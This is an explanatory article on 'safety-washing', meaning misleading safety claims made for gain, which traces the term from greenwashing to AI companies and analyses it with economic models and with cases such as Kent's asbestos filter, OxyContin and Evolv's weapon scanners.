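# Safety-washing: safety claims made for commercial or reputational gain, from tobacco to artificial intelligence

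## What safety-washing means and where the term comes from

Safety-washing means misleading people into thinking that a product, a company or a piece of research is safer than it is, or that its makers care more about safety than they do, when the makers benefit from that false belief. Some writers spell it "safetywashing".

Eight US states made this kind of accusation in October 2026, when they sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, the states say that OpenAI led people to think ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while undermining safety in pursuit of profit. These claims are still allegations, and OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

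The definition has four elements, and the states' complaint, if it is right, contains all of them.

1. Someone makes a claim about safety. It can be a sentence in an advertisement or a test score, or something wordless, such as a safety team that a company likes to show to journalists. Here the claim is that ChatGPT goes through adequate testing.
2. There is a gap between the claim and the facts, as far as the claimant knew those facts or could have learned them by reasonable checking. The states say that the testing was not adequate and that OpenAI could foresee the harm.
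3. An audience relies on the claim. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* mentions parents in particular, who have to decide whether a teenager may use the chatbot. In other cases the audience is a legislator, an investor or an engineer choosing an employer.
4. The claimant gains from that reliance. The states point to revenue. A company can also gain lighter regulation or an easier time hiring.

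### Lies, mistakes and slogans

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. It advertises that an outside laboratory checked 5,000 of the chatbot's answers about doses, but no such laboratory exists. This lie is safety-washing of the crudest sort.

Suppose instead that the laboratory exists and found 99 percent of 5,000 answers correct, but all the questions were about adults. The company prints the figure on a page addressed to parents. Every sentence on the page is true, but a parent is left with a belief about children's doses that nobody tested. A definition of safety-washing that required a lie would miss this case, which is much harder to detect than a false claim.

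An honest mistake is not safety-washing. Suppose the company had tested children's doses carefully, but a misprint in the laboratory's reference book made the score too high. Parents relied on the score and the company made money from it, but no reasonable check would have caught the misprint, and the company corrects the page as soon as it learns of the error. If it instead leaves the page unchanged until the end of the selling season, the mistake becomes safety-washing.

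Lawyers call phrases like "care you can trust" puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to prove false. Puffery can't be checked, so there is no gap between claim and fact to measure. The line between puffery and factual claims can shift, though. "The safest medicine chatbot you can buy" sounds like a slogan, but some buyers will read it as a ranking, which can be wrong.

Finally, imagine a rival that pays pharmacists to test children's doses, publishes the chatbot's errors next to its successes, and advertises the testing because it wants to outsell everyone else. This is safety marketing, and it is fine because the claim holds up, even though the rival profits. A profit motive is a good reason to check a safety claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is false, though people sometimes treat it as proof.

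A claim can be safety-washing even if the claimant did not intend to deceive, as long as they could have known better. The standard does not depend on intent because outsiders can rarely see what a company intended, and because people fool themselves. In an online discussion of the term, someone who had left a well-paid job to become an AI policy trainee in the European Parliament described having looked for work that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a weak idea of how it would make AI safer. They had met many others in the field who seemed to be doing the same.

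### Where AI companies make their safety claims

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing still happens inside these companies, so an outsider who wants to know whether a model is safe mostly has to rely on what its developer wrote.

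Much of that writing consists of test results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to score and compare AI models. A simple safety benchmark might contain several hundred harmful requests and count how many of them a model refuses. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of tests someone built. The claim can be no sounder than the tests. Kumari explains that a model may respond properly to a single harmful question, then comply when the user rephrases it or gradually shifts the context. A benchmark made of single questions would record that model as safe.

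Developers gather these results in a system card, their own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first assesses the model's abilities, in areas such as software engineering and financial analysis, and then describes tests of its safeguards, its honesty and its effect on users' wellbeing. The essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes developers for usually not explaining why their results mean that a model is safe. It says that models often seem to do well on tests of dangerous abilities, and that the companies don't explain why those scores should reassure anyone.

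A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules that states in advance which dangerous capabilities will trigger which precautions. The three main ones, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. They set thresholds, mainly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, at which the company says it will withhold or restrict a model. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges its own compliance and can change the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a finding that the largest developers have already weakened key commitments.

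Benchmarks, system cards and frameworks are legitimate things to publish, but they are also where a gap between claim and fact would be easiest to hide, because few readers can repeat the tests.

### From greenwashing to safetywashing

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. The stock example of greenwashing is the hotel bathroom card that asks guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which also lowers the hotel's laundry bill. Reusing towels probably does help the environment a little, but the card is greenwashing because it gives the impression that the hotel is acting out of concern for nature. Some accounts trace the word "greenwashing" to the hotel cards in the 1960s, while The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* dates it to the 1980s.

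"Ethics-washing" extended the idea to technology companies. A company engages in it when it uses an ethics board, a list of principles or sponsored research to appear responsible or to ward off regulation. A typical case would be an ethics board that meets twice a year and can't stop a product. Related terms have since appeared, including "ethics theatre" for making a show of one's ethics work and "ethics shopping" for adopting the least demanding guidelines.

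The similar term "AI-washing" means overstating how much AI a product contains or what that AI can do, rather than how safe it is. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes companies that add a bought-in model as a peripheral part of an existing product and call the result "AI-driven", and others whose supposedly automatic service depends on staff working out of sight. The Daily Upside also applies the term to executives who blame layoffs on AI because that sounds better than a shortage of money.

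The two kinds of overstatement can contradict each other. A company might tell investors that its software runs without human help and tell regulators that a person checks every decision. They overlap when a company hides how often its AI makes mistakes, since in medicine or finance an overstated accuracy figure is also an overstated safety figure. Both work because outsiders struggle to verify technical claims, a point that *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) makes about AI-washing and greenwashing.

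In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, proposed "safetywashing" as a name for the AI version of greenwashing. The post began with the oil company Chevron, which keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to a book that the contributor acknowledged was hostile to Chevron, the company spent many millions of dollars on television advertisements about the preserve. The AI example was a new company that wanted to train models to operate every piece of software with an interface for other programs, and that described its plan as the "safest path to general intelligence". The contributor understood the company to be arguing that the work would help safety by collecting feedback on what people want. The contributor suspected that the project did more harm than good, but was relying only on the company's website.

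AI safety was attracting more money and attention every year, so more people would gain by passing off their projects as safety work. The term was coined to help people notice this, since a thing is easier to notice when it has a name. It caught on at least locally, and one later commenter reported having used it every week or two for a year.

Another reader objected that the word wasn't new, and remembered hearing "safety-washing" a lot while working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps in Slack chats. No dated text supports this recollection, but it is believable. The word is easy to coin from "greenwashing" when a growing industry talks about safety, and at least one other writer reached the idea separately. Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, worked from greenwashing and "humanewashing", the practice of putting a picture of a rustic farm on eggs from an industrial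 one, and found the LessWrong post only after finishing a draft.

Vaintrob also gave the definition closest to the one above: misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when neither is true. The post lists ways a company can do this. It can choose whichever approach to safety is convenient, set up a safety team that it features in the press but gives little power, or promote the idea that people who worry about AI safety are crazy. The last is an odd example, because a company that does this isn't really claiming to be safe.

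### Two senses of the word

By 2023 the word had reached the research literature. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) defines safetywashing as overstating or misrepresenting one's commitment to safety by exaggerating how well one's procedures, methods or tests work. Its example is an organisation that publicises its dedication to safety but employs very few people on research that would improve it. This sense, in which a company misleads the public, is the one in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

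The survey then adds a second sense, in which people present work on an AI model's general ability as work on its safety. Suppose researchers make a model reason better. Because people prefer correct reasoning, the researchers could say that the model now adheres more closely to human values, when it has mostly become more capable.

This kind of relabelling is easy because ability and safety are entangled. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the common practice of adjusting a model to suit its users' preferences. The adjusted model produces less abusive language, which improves its score on a standard measure of safety. But users also prefer a cleverer assistant, so the same process makes the model better at planning and writing code. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, so the overall danger may rise along with the safety score. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that research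 should count as safety research only if it improves safety relative to general ability, and that researchers need to measure both. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later made that comparison on dozens of models.

The four elements still apply. The claim is that the work is safety research, and the audience is funders, reviewers and young scientists choosing a field. The gain is money or standing.

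As a remedy, colleagues of Hendrycks had in mind a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet, in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe and show that it doesn't merely advance general ability. In a comment on the LessWrong post, one critic predicted that the sheets would make matters worse, because almost any AI paper helps with safety in some far-fetched scenario, and researchers who are asked for one will supply it. A defender answered that researchers already make such claims in conversation and to funders, where nobody can hold them to what they said, and that a written claim at least gives critics something to attack. The defender seems right about papers already presented as safety research. For other papers the critic's worry stands, and the defender conceded some of it, preferring that sheets not be required at every conference.

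Some researchers have broadened the second sense further. *Safety Washing*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses the term for existing tests' systematic overestimation of a language model's safety. It presents the term as its own, also by analogy with greenwashing. This overestimation can happen without anyone deceiving others or gaining from it. Under the four-element definition, a test that overstates safety therefore becomes part of safety-washing only when a developer who should know better announces the score.

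### A word for other people's priorities

People who disagree about which dangers matter have accused each other of safety-washing. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three weeks later AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, criticised the summit in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The essay says that talk of future AI systems threatening humanity's existence draws attention away from well-documented harms that AI already does. It also says that developers' methods have little to do with safety engineering in aviation or nuclear power. Developers try to make a model's output more acceptable and reliable, it argues, but harm comes from how the model interacts with people and other systems in use, and reliable software can still be dangerous. The essay quotes Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology,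 who calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron.

Vaintrob makes nearly the opposite charge. One tactic listed in the post is using "safety" to mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful. So AlgoSoc would count a team's work on bias as real safety work, while Vaintrob may consider it a distraction.

A commenter on Vaintrob's post feared that the word would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety. In the commenter's example, a researcher who has looked into the arguments about human extinction, finds them flimsy, and works on the harms of present systems is making AI safer, but could be accused of safety-washing for saying so. The commenter also saw a difference from greenwashing, since a company's carbon emissions can be measured, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. Vaintrob accepted the concern about bludgeons but doubted that the right approach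 to climate or to humane farming is quite so settled. Vaintrob also distinguished people who work on sexist output because they think sexism matters from those who find AI safety too hard, pick sexist output because they know how to reduce it, and call that "safety". Vaintrob advised using narrower terms, such as "existential safety", so that listeners know which danger the speaker means.

The term is still spreading, and a column in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim applies it to AI executives' warnings about their technology when those warnings improve a company's reputation and replace concrete measures. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) uses the companies' public documents to trace their own ideas of what "safety" covers.

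A company can have different safety priorities from its audience without misleading anyone. If it says "we have reduced biased answers", and it has, the claim is true even if people think it should have worked on another problem. But if it has only reduced biased answers and says "we have made our model safe" to people worried about cyberattacks, it misleads them, because they will take "safe" to cover cyberattacks.

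## Why a false safety claim can pay

A company that overstates the safety of its product risks exposure, and the practice would die out if customers usually noticed. With many products they do notice. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them. Buyers can't judge a third kind, credence goods, even afterwards. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973, and their typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed the new part, or whether the mechanic installed one.

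*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a review of the research, mentions the folk remedy of asking the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. It also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors may differ from their patients in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons oversell to people who can't check.

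Safety is often a credence good because users rarely notice when a product is unsafe. Suppose the medicine chatbot from the earlier example seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, and a worse rival harms one in 1,000. After a year, at least 99.9 percent of each chatbot's users have not been seriously harmed, and nearly all of them would give it a good review. Only someone with records on many thousands of users could see that the rival is ten times as dangerous.

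### How false claims drive out honest ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His example is used cars, some of which are "lemons", or bad cars. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 dollars, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at 1,000 dollars or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 500 dollars to its owner and 750 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1,000. If the price drops to 600 dollars, the better cars leave the market, and the average remaining car is worth only 450 dollars to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars sell.

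False safety claims can drive out honest ones in a similar way. Suppose proper testing costs a chatbot maker $10 per customer, and customers would pay $15 extra for a chatbot they knew to be tested. If every maker claims to test and only half do, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay $7.50 extra. Honest makers now lose $2.50 on each customer. Some stop testing, customers grow more suspicious, and the extra payment shrinks again. Akerlof points out that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the legitimate business it destroys as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

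Akerlof chose cars as his example because they are easy to understand, rather than for realism, and real used cars do sell. A chatbot market would also survive, since people mostly buy chatbots for what they can do, but companies might lose the commercial reason to spend money on testing.

### The gain, the chance of detection and the penalty

A false claim pays when

G > q × F,

where G is what the company gains from the claim, q is the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and F is the penalty. F includes fines and damages, and also the customers who leave. If G is 100 million dollars and F is 400 million, the claim pays as long as q is below 25 percent. At 10 percent, the company expects to lose 40 million dollars in penalties and comes out 60 million ahead.

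A q of 25 percent is harder to reach than it sounds. If there is a 50 percent chance that anyone investigates, a 60 percent chance that the investigator finds the problem, and a 50 percent chance that a penalty follows, q is only 15 percent. Delay also helps the company. At an interest rate of 7 percent, a 400-million-dollar penalty ten years from now is equivalent to about 203 million today, so q would have to exceed 49 percent. A company also can't pay more than it has. If losing 150 million dollars would bankrupt it, a larger fine is no extra deterrent, and q would have to exceed 67 percent.

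The condition applies only if the company keeps G even when it is caught. If a court also takes back the gain, the claim pays only when (1 − q) × G exceeds q × F, and the threshold in the original example falls from 25 to 20 percent.

### Signals that an unsafe company can't afford

An honest company can escape the lemons problem with a costly signal, an act that a dishonest company wouldn't copy. The economist Michael Spence analysed such signals in 1973, using the example of job applicants who get an education partly to show employers that they are able. Applied to safety, his condition is that the signal must cost a safe company less than G and an unsafe company more than G.

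Suppose each of the two medicine chatbots has 200,000 users, and its maker considers promising a million dollars to every user it seriously harms. The safer chatbot seriously harms about 20 people a year, so the promise would cost its maker about 20 million dollars a year. The rival harms about 200, so its maker would have to pay about 200 million. If a reputation for safety is worth 100 million dollars a year, only the safer company will make the promise, and customers can take it as evidence of safety. The promise is good evidence only if the company has the money to pay and victims can prove that the chatbot harmed them.

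Expense alone doesn't make a claim credible. Chevron's butterfly advertisements were costly, but a cleaner oil company would have paid the same for the airtime, so the expense showed only that Chevron had money.

### When the threat of punishment produces silence

Companies often mislead by disclosing only the facts that favor them. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) gives the example of Royal Caribbean, which cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. It had installed the equipment on 3 of its 26 cruise ships, the ones that sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest. Their economic model of greenwashing, which they believe was the first, describes this selective disclosure.

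In the model, a company has two activities, and each turns out well with probability r. A success adds u to the company's market value and a failure adds a smaller amount, d. The manager learns each outcome early with probability θ and can publish or withhold it, but can't lie. If the manager publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist proves that the manager was hiding a failure, and the company loses P. The expected penalty is αP and the company can gain at most u − d, so comparing the two is the same as comparing qF with G.

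The penalty matters only to a manager who knows of one success and one failure. With no penalty, this manager always publishes the success alone. If αP is at least u − d, the manager never does so, and instead publishes both outcomes if the company's r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither if it is above.

For example, suppose u is 100 million dollars, d is zero and θ is one half, and the activist has a 10 percent chance of imposing a 400-million-dollar loss, an expected penalty of 40 million. A careless company succeeds 20 percent of the time and a careful one 90 percent. Each now has one success and one failure to report, and either company would be worth 100 million if it published both.

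| What the manager publishes | Careless company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 100 | 100 |
| The success alone, after the expected penalty | at most 80 | at most 150 |
| Nothing | about 22 | about 155 |

The careless company publishes both its success and its failure. Investors expected little of it, so the success is valuable news and the failure hardly surprises them. The careful company publishes nothing, because investors assume that a company with its reputation probably has successes it doesn't yet know about itself. Without the penalty, both companies would have published only the success. The threat of a penalty ends greenwashing at both, but the public hears less from the careful company than it would have otherwise.

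The penalty also works here at a detection rate of 10 percent, though the simple condition seemed to require 25. The lower rate is enough because investors already suspect that the company is hiding something, which reduces G. For the careless company, concealing the failure is worth at most 20 million dollars rather than the full 100 million.

The evidence fits the model only loosely. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies doubled the space they gave environmental matters in their annual reports after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. That agrees with the prediction that risky companies disclose more under scrutiny, but the oil companies may just have had more to explain. As evidence that some companies stay silent, Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews in which managers said they avoided promoting their good deeds for fear of looking self-serving.

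Silence becomes less attractive as θ rises, because investors who know that a manager has the facts will treat silence as bad news. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed records disclose everything, so Lyon and Maxwell favour policies that push companies to install systems for measuring their environmental effects. Without such policies, a manager in the model has no reason to install one, since it removes the excuse of not knowing. An AI developer could be in the same position. If people know that it has tested an AI model for some danger, they will ask for the results, but if it never ran the test, it can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem.

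### What drives companies to do it

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, examine why companies with poor environmental records describe those records positively. They treat the record as fixed, because a company can change what it says much faster than it can change its factories.

They consider weak regulation the main driver. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. In the condition above, q was very small. Customers and investors who want green companies increase G, and so do competitors. The bank UBS adopted a more progressive climate policy after an internal report showed that it lagged behind its rivals in public commitments.

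Other drivers make managers misjudge the trade-off. People give too much weight to immediate rewards, so a manager may announce an improvement today, sincerely intending to pay for it next year, and then put it off again. People are also too optimistic. Delmas and Burbano cite a survey of new entrepreneurs in which a third called their own success certain, although on average they gave businesses like theirs a 59 percent chance. An overoptimistic manager will underestimate q. Most of these drivers come from research on other kinds of business behaviour, so they are reasonable hypotheses about greenwashing more than findings.

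A company can also mislead people without anyone calculating the benefit. Delmas and Burbano suggest that a marketing department may overstate a product's merits because it rarely talks to the engineers. They also mention Bob Dudley, who became head of BP after the 2010 Macondo oil well explosion. The press accused him of doing little about safety except talking, but they say he may have been sincere and found that a huge company changes slowly.

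The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a more lasting version of this in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt many policies and departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. These policies often get in the way of daily work, so the organisation keeps them on paper and works as before, a practice called decoupling. For example, an AI company might require its safety team to review every release. If the product team ships every Thursday and a review takes a month, the reviewers may start approving releases after reading only summaries. Nobody is lying, because the executives who describe the rule to journalists believe in it and the reviewers do what they can in the time. But the company could easily discover that its reviews are superficial, so its claim about them is safety-washing under the definition used here.

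### Does safety sell?

Customers who don't care about safety give a company no reason to fake it. American carmakers long maintained that "safety doesn't sell", and their favourite evidence was Ford's campaign for its 1956 models. Ford fitted stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash, and sold seat belts and padding as extras, all under the name "Lifeguard". It set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote safety. Chevrolet, which advertised speed and style, pulled ahead, and early in 1956 Ford's management ordered a return to the usual themes. The Henry Ford museum's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* repeats the conventional view that selling safety did not increase car sales. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) says that people still debate why Ford dropped the package.

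Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a report for the US road-safety agency, argues that Ford's safety campaign worked. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell by 26.6 percent, and Ford's share of new cars rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Chevrolet had a restyled car that year and Ford didn't. Ford said that 45 percent of its buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered the belts, though Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2 percent. By comparison, only 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year. Demand for buckles rose from about 50 a month to 1,000 a day, and Ford couldn't keep its dealers supplied. Ronan repeats an allegation, mainly from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, that Ford gave up the campaign because General Motors executives, who thought talk of crashes was bad for the whole industry, pressed it to stop.

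Some of these numbers come from a Ford press release, and nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign. Still, the numbers make it hard to believe that safety drove customers away. A minority of customers would pay extra for safety, which is enough to give a false claim some value.

That minority couldn't easily tell good belts from bad. When Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Ford's claims had better support. According to Ronan, researchers at Cornell University who studied thousands of accidents found that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries and that the belts were 60 percent effective in reducing injuries.

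Volvo is the usual counterexample to the slogan. In 1959 it introduced the three-point belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let other carmakers use the patent for free. It then sold cars on its reputation for safety for decades, though this doesn't show how many sales the belt produced. Giving away the patent isn't a clear case of Spence's signal, because a careless company that owned it would have given up about the same royalties. The better reason to believe Volvo was that anyone with a crash laboratory could test the belt.

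### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Few buyers of AI can run a comparable test. A hospital could ask the medicine chatbot a few hundred questions, but it would need about 30,000 answers in a row without a dangerous mistake to be 95 percent sure that the chatbot makes one less than once in 10,000 answers. If the developer then updated the chatbot, that result might no longer apply. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's economic model of credence goods, competition can keep sellers honest, but only if customers can verify what they received or hold the seller liable for a bad result, and if some other conditions are met. People who buy AI often can't verify the testing, and may struggle to prove that the AI caused an injury.

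The worst harms from AI may also be rare and severe. When a harm is rare, a false safety claim can go undetected for years, and when it is severe, the damage may exceed what the company could pay. But if a developer says that its chatbot never insults people, thousands of users will try to make it do so and post the results the same day. Ordinary use provides no such test of a claim that the model can't help someone build a biological weapon.

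Finally, a safety claim reaches investors, recruits and legislators as well as customers. A claim that adds 20 million dollars in sales might also add 50 million in investment and save 30 million by heading off a regulation, which makes G 100 million even if most customers ignore the claim. Investors can hire experts before investing, though the experts may see only what the company shows them. Recruits can't check much beforehand, but a company's commitment to safety is closer to an experience good for them, because they can judge it after a few months on the job. Some of them leave and talk about what they saw, which raises q. Legislators can order a company to hand over documents, but they have to suspect something first.

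## Selling a dangerous product as the safer one

When customers learn that a product can hurt them, some stop buying it. The seller can keep many of these customers by offering a new version that supposedly lacks the danger. A smoker who was about to quit switches to filter cigarettes, or a doctor who distrusts a painkiller prescribes the new formula. If the new version isn't really safer, the claim does more damage than most false advertising, because the people who believe it were about to protect themselves.

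### Kent's asbestos filter

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer, and in December 1952 *Reader's Digest* brought the news to a mass audience with an article called "Cancer by the Carton". That same year the tobacco company Lorillard introduced Kent, a cigarette with what it called the Micronite filter, and advertised Kent as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". According to the article *Filter Factory*, Lorillard also said its search for a filter had ended in an atomic energy plant and called the filter material "completely harmless".

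The filter in Lorillard's Kent cigarettes was a roll of crepe paper holding loose fibers of cotton, cellulose acetate and crocidolite, or blue asbestos, which many experts regard as the most hazardous of the six asbestos minerals. The filter did part of what Lorillard promised, reportedly removing 40 to 60 percent of the tar and nicotine from the smoke. A smoker who compared brands by tar alone would have had good reason to choose Kent.

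Longo, Rigler and Slade (1995) smoked Kents from unopened packs of the period and found crocidolite asbestos in the first two puffs of every cigarette. One filter contained about 10 milligrams of it. At the rate they observed, a pack-a-day smoker would have inhaled more than 131 million asbestos structures longer than 5 micrometers each year, or about 18,000 per cigarette. The cigarettes were about forty years old when tested, so fresh Kents may have released more or less.

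Longo and colleagues estimate that Lorillard sold 11.7 billion of these cigarettes up to mid-1956. *Filter Factory* says the asbestos filter remained in use until at least 1957 and puts the total above 13 billion.

Nobody knows how many smokers the filter harmed. Dodson and Hammar (2006) describe a 67-year-old woman who died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Her lungs contained crocidolite, a type of asbestos, and her only documented exposure to asbestos was smoking these cigarettes between 1952 and 1956. The evidence of harm to the workers who made the filters is much clearer. Talcott and colleagues (1989) traced 33 men who had worked with the asbestos at a Massachusetts filter factory in 1953 and found that 28 had died, compared with about eight expected from ordinary death rates.

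Lorillard couldn't have known all of this in 1952, since researchers didn't establish the link between crocidolite and mesothelioma until 1960. But doctors had known for decades that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs, and Britain had regulated the dust since 1931. Before calling an asbestos filter "completely harmless", Lorillard could have checked whether fibers came off it. That makes the claim safety-washing by the definition used here, whatever Lorillard's executives believed.

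Lorillard may have replaced its asbestos filter for commercial reasons, since it was expensive and so dense that smokers had to draw hard to taste anything. The company kept the name Micronite for the replacement. Filter cigarettes grew from about 1 percent of the American market in 1952 to around half by the end of the decade. Light cigarettes later reassured another generation of smokers.

### OxyContin

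Doctors had long feared that patients would become addicted to opioids, the family of painkillers that includes morphine. OxyContin, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in December 1995, seemed to address that fear. Its maker, Purdue Pharma, had designed the tablet to release the opioid oxycodone over twelve hours. Purdue stated on the label that this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug.

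OxyContin's label said that the drug's slow absorption "is believed" to reduce abuse, the idea being that a drug which enters the blood slowly gives less of a high. No clinical trial had tested whether people abused OxyContin less, and the label didn't make clear who believed this or why. The reasoning also applied only to a whole tablet. Because each tablet had to last twelve hours, it could hold far more oxycodone than an ordinary pill, and anyone who crushed it got the full dose at once. The label warned about this danger to patients. Purdue's own testing showed that a person could extract about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a 10-milligram tablet by crushing it, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton. The FDA had the claim about reduced abuse removed from the label in 2001.

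Purdue also trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was "less than one percent", according to Van Zee's 2009 history of OxyContin's marketing. One source for the figure was a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it.

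That is 0.03 percent, so "less than one percent" was true of Porter and Jick's patients. But these patients were in hospital, mostly for a short time, and the letter didn't cover what happened to them after they went home. Purdue's representatives were talking to doctors about patients with chronic pain, who might take OxyContin for months or years. In 2015, Vowles and colleagues reviewed the research on such patients and put the average rate of addiction at 8 to 12 percent. The representatives did what the maker of the medicine chatbot in the first section did when it showed parents an accuracy score from questions about adults.

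Leung and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter, and Inverse reports that 439 of these used it to support the safety of opioids. Most of the citing papers didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. The Washington Times (2017) mentions a "sizable increase" in citations after OxyContin arrived. Journalists also inflated the letter. A 1990 piece in *Scientific American* called it an "extensive study" and a 2001 story in *Time* called it a "landmark study", according to the Wikipedia article *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*. The Christian Science Monitor's critical account, *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*, wrongly says that nearly 40,000 patients received the drugs. Only about a third of them did, as Becker points out in the medical journal *BMJ*.

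A doctor who read the claim in a dozen papers might have thought a dozen studies supported it. Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. That seems likely, though we can't tell from a count of citations how many prescriptions the letter caused.

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. It admitted that some supervisors and employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had promoted the drug as less addictive and less subject to abuse than other pain medications. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and they and the company agreed to pay a total of about 634 million dollars. The penalty came more than a decade after OxyContin's launch and was smaller than the drug's sales in 2000 alone, which had reached about 1.1 billion dollars,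 up from 48 million in 1996. Sales aren't profit, but the gain from the false claim appears to have exceeded the penalty.

Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty again in 2020, to three felonies. Two concerned kickbacks meant to increase prescriptions. The third included misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration, which limits how much of each opioid companies may make. Purdue told the agency it had an effective program for keeping its drugs off the illegal market, but it had kept selling through doctors it had good reason to suspect. The settlement was nominally worth more than 8 billion dollars, but Purdue was already bankrupt and could pay only a fraction of that.

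### Evolv's weapon scanners

AI companies often say their products are safer than the older technology they replace. Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from harmless belongings. Schools make up half its business. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceiving these schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and would cut labor costs by 70 percent.

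The FTC alleged that in October 2022 an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If half the students in a school of 1,000 set off the scanner with nothing dangerous on them, staff must do 500 unnecessary searches every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced another, more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand, which made the scanner more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

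Making a detector more sensitive helps it find more weapons but also causes more false alarms, so a school needs to know both the share of weapons found and the share of false alarms at the same setting. NBC Chicago reports that a school district in Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on the scanners. They found five knives but repeatedly gave false alarms for things like laptops. Those results are hard to judge without knowing how many knives got through or what metal detectors would have found.

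Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The proposed order prohibited it from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or test results, and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC announced no fine. Evolv replied that the agency had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology, and a scanner can indeed be useful without living up to its advertising. But schools were paying extra for a claimed advantage over metal detectors, which the FTC alleged Evolv couldn't support.

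### Counting crashes at Tesla and Waymo

Carmakers can compare their software with human drivers because the police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. The result still depends heavily on which crashes and drivers the carmakers choose.

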